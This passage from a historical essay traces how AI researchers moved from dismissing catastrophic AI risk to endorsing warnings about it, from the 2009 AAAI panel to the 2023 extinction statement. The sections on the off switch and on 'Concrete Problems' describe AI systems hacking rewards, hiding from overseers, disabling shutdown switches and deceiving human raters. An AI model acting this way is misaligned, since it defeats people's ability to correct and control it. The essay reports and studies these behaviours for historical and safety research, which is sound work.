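One subgroup of the panel dealt with short-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and another with law and ethics. A third considered the pace of progress and the fear of losing control. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The third subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

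The chairs' interim report does not contain that explanation. It comes closest when it remarks that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. In 2009 this was good evidence that no catastrophe was close, but much weaker evidence about the middle of the century. The panel proposed to reassure the public about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, even though some panellists wanted more technical work on the subject, which the chairs thought would help show how likely one was.

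Somebody later emailed David McAllester, a panel member, to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the reasons. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and that he was trying as hard as he could to make it happen. Horvitz also admitted to mixed feelings in an interview. The published consensus did not reflect considerable disagreement, including over whether such a chain reaction would be welcome.

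The panel did give the subject some legitimacy. Its members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and such research later became a large part of AI safety.

About five years later, Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* described a change of mind among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. He attributed the change mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed somebody would supply a description of the world, and they could now connect those methods to working perception. He also cited deep learning and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

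His list includes no book, open letter or famous supporter, which supports the view that people were persuaded mainly by progress in AI itself. But it is one man's list, and a scientist may prefer to credit technical results rather than a famous supporter such as Stephen Hawking. Selman also noted that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. If he is right, the experts of 2009 were poorly placed to tell the public what AI would be unable to do.

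### Stanford's hundred-year study

Horvitz next persuaded Stanford to host a study that would report on AI every five years for a century. In its founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz listed loss of control as one of 18 topics and asked what research might make it less likely. He also asked whether public anxiety could slow or stop valuable research, and wrote that studies should address such anxieties even if they were unwarranted.

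The first report, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came from a panel of 17 led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. The study's standing committee had asked the panel to consider a typical North American city up to 2030. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and said that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to soon. It also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

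Russell, who had just announced his new centre at Berkeley, accepted the report's statement that there was no imminent threat. But he objected to the implication that there was no long-term risk either, according to gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Max Tegmark said some AI researchers thought the panel too pessimistic about superhuman machines. Etzioni, who had helped write the report, replied to alarmists in general that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

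Russell was right about the gap. The study covered 15 years of city life, so it could support a finding about those years but could not show what was possible in the longer run. That finding held up fairly well at least until early 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* still found no immediate risk. The panel also believed that each use of AI needed years of specialised research, a view that general-purpose language models had made obsolete within about six years.

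The AAAI panel and the Stanford study had many of the same people behind them. Five of Stanford's 17 panellists, including Stone and Etzioni, had served on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven members of the standing committee. Counting the second verdict as fresh evidence would therefore be the same mistake as counting Hawking's and Tegmark's signatures separately.

### Mars, whales and a survey

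Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal. He wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that fearing an evil superintelligence now "is like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars". He repeated the line at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and again the following year.

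In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no "realistic path" from current work to the feared outcome. This was a fair description of the technology, since most of the value of deep learning then came from systems that learned from labelled examples, but it was weaker as a forecast. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Many other technologies that experts doubted never arrived, but the example shows that an expert can fail to see a path that somebody else is about to find.

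Ng also said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. This was his best argument, and Russell had partly conceded it in 2014 when he told GiveWell that the field lacked a technical framework. It is a reason for one researcher to work on something else, but it does not show that nobody should look for a framework.

In 2017 Ng said that there was no clear path to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years, and that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). His point about sentience does not address the argument for catastrophic risk, since a system can pursue the wrong goal effectively without feeling anything.

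Ng also relied on other researchers' prestige. He hoped that criticism from thoughtful researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun would "finally lay that argument to rest". Bengio agreed with him at the time. David Krueger, whom Bengio supervised, recalls that Bengio blamed the concern on people reading too much science fiction, played it down on Radio Canada, and argued in the laboratory that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. The whale example rebuts the claim that size alone produces intelligence, but Bostrom did not argue that. Bengio later changed his mind, which weakened Ng's appeal to authority.

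Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey of AI researchers in 2016. He wrote that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity, but the survey had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and Dafoe rightly objected that the survey could not support Etzioni's claim. Russell had given that answer himself, and they complained that Etzioni had counted him as unworried. They wrote that by the same logic, people should ignore climate change.

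### Present harms and the *Nature* editorial

By 2023 critics found it harder to call the subject premature and increasingly called it a distraction. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to a warning from the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on the problems of today. Newspapers could now quote Oxford professors on both sides of the debate.

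*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is a good argument against signatories who believed the danger was immediate, but it has less force against those who expected it in ten or twenty years.

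Senior European researchers, including Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter, similarly described superhuman AI in The Conversation as even more speculative than general AI. An editorial in the journal *Nature* then told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such narratives "fearmongering". *Nature* owes its prestige to its choice of papers across all the sciences, not to special knowledge of AI, so the editorial, much like Hawking's warnings, relied on prestige earned outside AI.

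Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights.

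The number does not mean much, because Price and Connelly never say what would correspond to a single flight. The principle would also oblige *Nature* to take seriously every imaginable catastrophe that nobody has shown to be extremely unlikely. They make a better, narrower complaint that many leading AI scientists had raised the concern and the editors had no comparable body of expertise on the other side. Price had co-founded Cambridge's existential risk centre and Connelly was its director, so they were defending their own subject.

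Whether talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms is an empirical question. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that people should discuss both.

### The sceptics since then

LeCun has become the most prominent sceptic among the pioneers of deep learning, but his position in the mid-2010s was milder. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said in a talk that human-level AI was not near, that it would raise important issues when it was, and that people should talk about them but not yet act. He thus granted the subject some legitimacy but denied that it was urgent. ITIF (2015) reported that Manuela Veloso, another member of the AAAI panel, told a 2015 event that the benefits of most technologies outweigh their risks, but that she also wanted more money for research on building protections into AI.

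"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the most developed case against the catastrophic view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. The AAAI panel promised a reasoned finding of this kind but did not supply one. However, slow adoption offers less protection than they suggest if a very capable system could do great damage before most organisations had adopted it.

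The third report of Stanford's study appeared in November 2026. Constantin (2026) says in *Stanford AI100 report* that it found scaling, or improving AI with more data and computing power, to be hitting limits. If that is right, the danger would be more distant but could still be real. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the panel, also pointed to the growing concentration of power over AI in the Max Planck Society interview *AI has become a major force shaping our world*.

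### Caution or protecting the field's image

The sceptics accepted hopeful forecasts more readily than alarming ones, which general caution about forecasting does not explain. McCarthy thought it too early to speculate about risks but was confident that AI would improve policy. The AAAI panel doubted predictions of disaster but shared a "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI's influence on the world. The Stanford panel expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon and city-dwellers to own fewer cars. Part of this difference is reasonable, since self-driving cars already existed as prototypes and superintelligent machines did not, but it is hard to explain all of it that way.

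The sceptics also openly worried about public fear. The Stanford panel wrote that suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground. Horvitz believed that delays in bringing AI to hospitals and roads were already causing deaths. Someone who believed this had an honest reason to calm the public, since protecting AI's image would have seemed to him a way to save lives.

Leading AI researchers therefore refused to take up the subject partly out of caution and partly to protect their field. The sceptics had the stronger case on timing until at least 2012. They went beyond their evidence when they moved from "not soon" to "probably never", and concern for the field's reputation is a more plausible explanation for that claim than for their doubts about timing.

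### The cost to younger researchers

Senior researchers were ridiculed as well as students. The think tank ITIF labelled leading AI researchers Luddites, and Russell and Tegmark replied that managing the effects of powerful technology was common sense. Etzioni's 2016 article quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised for using the remark. Russell and Bostrom had secure posts and could withstand mockery, but a student who saw how senior people talked about them might well have kept quiet.

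Krueger's memoir is the fullest first-hand account. He began his master's degree at Montreal in 2013 and at first was "basically laying low". When Bengio circulated his radio interview, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. Krueger wrote 21 of the replies that followed and Bengio wrote 11, so he was arguing in front of the whole group with a man whose support could determine whether his career succeeded or failed. He says almost everyone he talked to about the subject in those years openly mocked him or called him crazy or a fear-monger.

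He does not report losing a post, a grant or a paper because of it, and he later became a professor. But he was also persistent enough to send 21 emails to his supervisor's mailing list. Students who were less committed to the subject or more worried about their references might have dropped it after the first odd look, and would have had little reason to write a memoir about it.

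## Restating the subject so that computer scientists would accept it

In his first email to Bengio's laboratory, Krueger also criticised people on his own side. A group that included Stuart Russell had just published a research agenda on AI, and Krueger thought the agenda "fails to convey a proper sense of urgency". He added that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support".

He shared the authors' concern but objected to their framing. A framing includes the problem's name, the harms it covers, how soon people expect them, how people study them and what counts as success. These choices affect who can take part. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, for example, that if AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, it excludes philosophical arguments about whether machines would seek power, even though the philosophers also want to prevent harm.

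### From friendly machines to robust ones

Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI". He tried to design a benevolent artificial mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length text that the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* dates to 2001. Burden quotes him as expecting the first AI that could rewrite itself to have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so for him everything depended on whether it would use that power kindly. He later suggested that such a machine should do what people would agree on if they knew more and thought faster. Burden calls this a design philosophy and notes that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement it required.

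A computer scientist could do little with this in 2001, because there was no such machine to experiment on and nobody could tell whether a design would work until somebody built it.

People were still using the name "friendly AI" in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Russell, Horvitz and the founders of DeepMind were among the organisers. They admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists sessions on jobs, law and the arrival of human-level AI, and a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" on whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky was on the panel.

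The open letter that followed, dated 11 January in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), is much milder. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls". The letter's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone could oppose. Yudkowsky and Hawking signed it, but so did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni. Bengio also signed, although he was playing down the danger on the radio at about that time.

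The AAAI printed the letter in its magazine six years after the association's own panel had proposed reassuring the public. By then the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of many AAAI Fellows, according to the editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published the agenda attached to the letter under the same title. It starts with short-term questions such as unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars, and privacy. Long-term questions follow, with superintelligence at the very end, where the agenda quotes the AAAI panel and Stanford's hundred-year study in support of research on it. The agenda makes a modest case for the long-term work, arguing that a "non-negligible" chance of human-level AI is enough to justify some spending, just as people insure their homes against unlikely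 fires. Even so, some people called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark denied.

Within days, on 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, says the wide agreement behind the letter moved him to donate, and quotes him as saying that leading researchers considered AI safety important, though the letter does not use the phrase "AI safety". Musk already advised the Cambridge centre and probably needed little persuading, but the signatures gave him a respectable reason to cite.

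In July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. The winners included the presidents of two leading AI societies and a past president of the AAAI. One project at MIRI dealt openly with superintelligence, while others covered autonomous weapons, the economy and AI systems that explain their decisions.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and described the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. It was pleased with the results, but noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Small budgets may have been part of the reason. The programme reached the leaders of the profession more easily than it reached deep learning researchers, whose methods were about to dominate the field.

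The framing also changed with the audience. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced one of the grants as funding for work on "the long-term prospect" of smarter-than-human machines. On the same day, in the press release about all 37 grants, Max Tegmark criticized the "Terminator scenario" because it "distracts from the real issues".

### Accidents, proofs and helpful answers

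Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went further in making the subject look like ordinary machine learning. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as superintelligence, they said, but one "need not invoke" these, and doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office:

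- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a side effect).
- It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away, and has to guess (the problem of scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It moves to a factory, where habits it learned in the office are dangerous (distributional shift).

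Each problem came with experiments that researchers could run immediately. One was to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. A doctoral student could have done this in 2016 without having any opinion on whether AI might cause human extinction.

The paper mentions Bostrom's institute and MIRI only near the end, under the heading "Futurist Community". Machine learning researchers had closer ties to that community than this placement suggests. Co-author Paul Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme, and Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications.

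*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set aside privacy, discrimination and deliberate misuse as related but separate topics. Its definition of accidents also puts the fault in the technical design, so it barely covers a company that releases a system too early because a rival is about to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects that such frameworks handle badly.

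Russell remained concerned with the long-term danger but changed the test of success. After founding his centre at Berkeley, he argued for "provably beneficial" AI. The machine would start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Its designers would try to prove that it would benefit people, and computer scientists greatly respect proofs. However, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had warned in their research agenda that nobody could straightforwardly prove a system beneficial, because "beneficial" had no formal definition. Russell responded by defining benefit in terms of people's preferences. This makes proofs possible, but their value depends on that definition and on the assumptions about human behaviour.

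The subject became popular more because it was useful than because of any of these texts. Around 2020, large language models could do many things that ordinary users struggled to make them do. Developers dealt with this by asking people to compare pairs of answers, training a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then training the language model to give answers that the second model rated highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with such feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI called this work alignment. The 2015 agenda had used the word for giving powerful machines human values, but many researchers now used it for making a chatbot follow instructions.

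In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher who recently told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

| Text or period | Name of the goal | Harms included | Time horizon | Method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Friendly AI | A self-improving machine that uses its power against people | Whenever AI can redesign itself | Argument about how to design a mind | The machine stays benevolent as it improves |
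| The 2015 letter and Russell and colleagues | Robust and beneficial AI | Unemployment, weapons, loss of privacy, unreliable software, loss of control | Short term first, then long term | Computer science, law, economics and ethics | AI does what people want |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | AI safety | Accidents caused by poor design | Current systems and their successors | Machine learning experiments | Fewer failures in tests |
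| Russell, after 2016 | Provably beneficial AI | Machines that pursue the wrong objective | Mostly long term | Mathematical models of a person and a machine | A proof, given certain assumptions |
| Language model developers, from about 2020 | Alignment | Unhelpful, false or offensive answers | The current product | Training on human judgements | People prefer the answers |

### The off switch

The fear that a machine will resist being switched off appears in nearly all of these texts, but in very different forms.

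In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent" for an AI whose intelligence rises suddenly. The programmers would ask the AI to delay its rapid self-improvement while they catch up, according to the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*. This safeguard only works if the AI agrees to wait.

The 2015 letter does not mention that AI systems might resist being shut down or given a new purpose. The last part of the agenda's long-term section treats such resistance as a case of instrumental convergence and calls for research into "corrigible" systems, which would not resist. This is already more precise, because it attributes the resistance to a system's pursuit of its goals rather than to malice.

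Researchers at MIRI and their collaborators had tried to solve a simple version of the problem, in which the designers choose how much the system values having its shutdown button pressed. Burden explains why no choice works. If the value is too low, the system stops people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the system behaves badly so that they will press it. If the designers set it so that the system values both outcomes equally, the system can gain by taking wild gambles and getting itself switched off whenever one goes wrong.

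*Concrete Problems* mentions the subject once, in an aside, calling it "an interesting problem in its own right". Its cleaning robot comes closest to resisting control when it hides from people so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. An experimenter can build a robot that does this, which is a real gain. But a reader who knows the problem only in this form may wonder why anyone is afraid, since the owner can always unplug the robot.

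Russell's group at Berkeley produced the most exact version, known as the off-switch game. Suppose a robot calculates a 60 percent chance that its plan will do its owner 10 points of good and a 40 percent chance that it will do 10 points of harm. Disabling the switch and going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, if the owner knows whether the plan is good and stops only a bad one. So a robot designed to pursue its owner's goals, but uncertain what they are, should leave the switch alone.

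The example also shows that the robot should defer to an owner who makes mistakes only as long as the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. At 60 percent confidence, it should accept an owner who is wrong up to 40 percent of the time. At 99 percent confidence, it should disable the switch unless the owner is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's story could not have produced a threshold like this. An overconfident robot is therefore dangerous even if it is trying to help its owner. The model does not explain how to build a robot with the right goal and the right amount of doubt, and Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems of this kind were still a long way off.

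Training a chatbot on people's preferences barely tests whether it would let people switch it off. Raters judge its answers, and it can say that it would accept being shut down whether or not it would. Burden argues that the old problem of machines resisting shutdown would return in a sufficiently advanced system, because a machine that learns to win approval can do so by deceiving the people who give it, and eventually by making sure they cannot interfere.

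### How deliberate the change was

The Puerto Rico programme included three hours on an intelligence explosion, but the letter that followed within a week left it out. This is good evidence that somebody chose the milder words deliberately. The omission had an innocent reason, since the letter was meant to state what a broad group could agree on, but keeping to common ground is also a way to gain wider support.

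The motive behind *Concrete Problems* is harder to judge. *Concrete Problems* openly gives precision as its reason, and its five problems are indeed more precise than anything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Krueger, however, thinks people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to legitimise work on extinction by broadening it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He has also written that the version of AI safety that entered the mainstream was "sanitized" and "x-risk-free" (x-risk means existential risk), and that people had to present it that way to the rest of the field.

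Critch and Krueger described the result in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), writing that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They compared their agenda with others that included the 2015 priorities, *Concrete Problems* and one from MIRI with "superintelligence" in its title, so researchers had evidently been willing to write about very powerful machines but not, at length, about human extinction.

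Critch and Krueger gave four possible reasons why existential safety had received little attention in computer science. It involves so many people's interests that it is a hard goal for a single researcher. Computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also applied to smaller problems, which made better examples. And the subject's association with science fiction put some academics off. Only the last reason is plainly about reputation. Critch and Krueger welcomed the overlap with smaller problems as "a feature, not a bug", but warned that a technique that works on present systems and fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

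"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" uses the term "existential safety" to keep the two meanings separate. It lists 29 research directions, including one on shutdown, and discusses how each might help prevent extinction and what harm it might do.

Much of this evidence comes from Krueger, who wrote the 2015 email and the later recollections and co-wrote the 2020 agenda. He had wanted blunter language from the start, so he may see more strategy in other people's caution than there was. The Puerto Rico programme and the letter independently support his account of 2015, but there is little evidence for 2016 beyond his opinion.

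### Safetywashing

Once safety meant fewer accidents and better answers, almost any improvement in a model could pass for progress on safety. Critics call this safetywashing, after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment.

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues studied how easily gains in capability could be reported as progress in safety. They combined each of dozens of language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely the results of safety tests followed that score. On many of the safety tests, the more capable models did better. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety research and still report that safety had improved. On some tests the more capable models did worse, for instance because they knew more that could help somebody make a weapon.

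These results are dated, because both the models and the tests are from 2024 or earlier. The method is still useful for checking whether a safety score would have risen anyway as models became more capable. A test closely linked to capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer medical mistakes is safer for patients, whatever the reason. Burden reports Ben Garfinkel's argument that safety and capability are naturally entangled, because understanding what people intend is part of being intelligent. But a system can understand what people intend without having the goal of doing it, and the early writers were worried about its goals.

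### New researchers and usable methods

The new framing gave researchers problems they could work on and publish. Burden says the work shifted from mostly theoretical to increasingly empirical after 2014, and credits deep learning with showing what advanced AI might look like. Because the restatements came just as researchers had something to test, it is hard to say how many of the new papers resulted from the framing and how many from deep learning.

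Scalable oversight began as a modest problem in a 2016 paper that set extreme scenarios aside. The example was a robot that could not keep asking people which objects were rubbish. It has since grown into a field of research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, which bears directly on loss of control. In one method, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone decides who won. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how researchers can already test such methods. They choose a task on which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, let the supervisor try to get good work out of the model, and ask the expert to mark the result.

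The practical uses of alignment research attracted far more people. Krueger recalls that this practical research grew slowly for a few years and then surged from 2020. At every conference he met students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. Within a few years, he says, most of the field accepted that there was an alignment problem, but thought it had nothing to do with extinction.

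From 2021, however, established professors approached him with serious worries about extinction. He attributes this to how well the models were working, not to anything he or other safety researchers had written. Even then, people tended to hint at their concern first to see how their colleagues would react.

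## Warnings from the founders of deep learning

In the spring of 2023, several famous people made headlines by warning about AI. They included Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the statesman Henry Kissinger, according to TribLive's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). The concerns of AI researchers attracted particular attention. The best known of these researchers was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Nearly all of today's AI grew out of their work on neural networks.

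Unlike Stephen Hawking, Hinton and Bengio are experts in the technology. When they warn that AI might end humanity, they also admit that they may have helped to bring this about. People reasonably give more weight to an admission that goes against the speaker's own interest.

An endorsement is stronger evidence when it comes from a scientist who would hate to believe the claim than from a person who profits from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scientist has a 10 percent chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a reader who started at 1 percent should move to about 9 percent. If the person who profits would endorse the claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is only 1.5, and the same reader should move to about 1.5 percent.

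### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was 75 and a vice-president at Google when he told the company in March 2023 that he was leaving (Popular Science, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). At the start of May he explained in a newspaper interview that he wanted to speak freely about the harm AI could do (Metz (2023), *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). Part of him now regretted his life's work. When people used to ask how he could work on something dangerous, he quoted Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it (AI Business, *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*).

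Hinton's forecast had changed most. TheMilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", a view he no longer held. Two days after the interview appeared, he gave his reasons at a conference, and Brown summarised them in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

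Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But language models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain and, by his estimate, contained a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Identical copies of a model can also train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired alike. Hinton's example was quantum mechanics, which one person can teach another only through long and painful explanation.

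Hinton then argued that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control. Philosophers had already made this argument, known as instrumental convergence, and Bostrom had made it famous years before. Hinton had spent decades studying how networks learn and copy one another, but he was endorsing other people's reasoning about what a machine would do with power. His testimony is therefore much better evidence that very capable machines could arrive soon than that they would turn against people.

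Geoffrey Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than the headlines suggested. He left partly because of his age, and he said that Google had done nothing wrong. Still, he was close to retirement with his reputation intact, and he did not have to tell a newspaper that he had doubts about his life's work.

### Bengio's change of mind

In the mid-2010s, Bengio publicly played down worries about catastrophic risk from AI. He says he changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

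In early May, AI Business still listed Bengio with LeCun as not quite agreeing with Hinton. Bengio and Hinton did differ in emphasis. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), Bengio described four ways in which an AI system might act against people's interests. The main one was a malicious person ordering the system to do harm. The others were a badly specified goal, harmful subgoals that the system invents itself, and a kind of evolutionary pressure that favours selfish systems.

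Bengio had heard the case for catastrophic risk long before, but Krueger's emails to the laboratory had not persuaded him. If a chatbot later changed his mind, the cause was AI's own progress, and his prestige helped to spread the conclusion afterwards. It would then be difficult to say how much of the later acceptance was due to progress and how much to prestige.

### The extinction statement

Krueger, by then a professor at Cambridge, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he had initiated the best-known warning of 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May. The full statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

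According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aimed to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. If ten professors all worry privately about extinction, but each expects the other nine to laugh, none of them will speak. A public list of names can end the silence even if it changes nobody's estimate of the danger.

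With this, the organisers openly sought legitimacy more than credibility. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*) that even within AI many people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". His view fits the surveys in which many AI researchers did not dismiss extinction.

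The organisers used prestige with some care. They first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, and then took it to the big AI companies, where the chief executives and some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed when the centre published it. The press release introduced them by their credentials: the writers of the standard textbooks on AI, three Turing Award winners, and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio. One of the three Turing winners, Martin Hellman, had won for cryptography.

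The centre's website divided the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The first group includes Eric Horvitz. His signature is perhaps the most telling on the list, because he had set up the AAAI panel that proposed in 2009 to reassure the public about loss of control.

Some signatories were less worried about extinction than their signatures suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier regretted signing within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention but not panic, and he admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". He resolved to stop signing group statements. He also quoted the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who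 suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a long way off.

Hendrycks had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign. A longer text would have lost some of them, but readers would have learned what the rest believed. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he signed because the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and might deal with one such problem in time. That is a decent reason to sign, but it isn't evidence about AI. Meyer also thought the lack of detail suited the company heads, since it committed them to nothing.

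### A journal, a prize and a call for prohibition

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They warned of an irreversible loss of human control and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Less than a year earlier, *Nature*'s editors had told readers to stop talking about doomsday, so two of the most prestigious scientific journals had now published opposite views. The article appeared in *Science*'s section for policy arguments rather than research findings, a difference that readers who know only the journal's name could easily miss.

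That October Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks. He used the attention to repeat his opinions on risk, which had nothing to do with the prize. The award makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of prestige from that of evidence. Hinton knew no more about AI the day after the announcement than the day before, so if newspapers and officials took the same warning more seriously afterwards, prestige must have been the cause.

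In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another short statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Unlike the 2023 sentence, it made a specific demand, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon did. The organisers presumably wanted to show support from across society, but neither man is an AI expert, so their signatures don't strengthen the founders' testimony about the technology.

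### The International AI Safety Report

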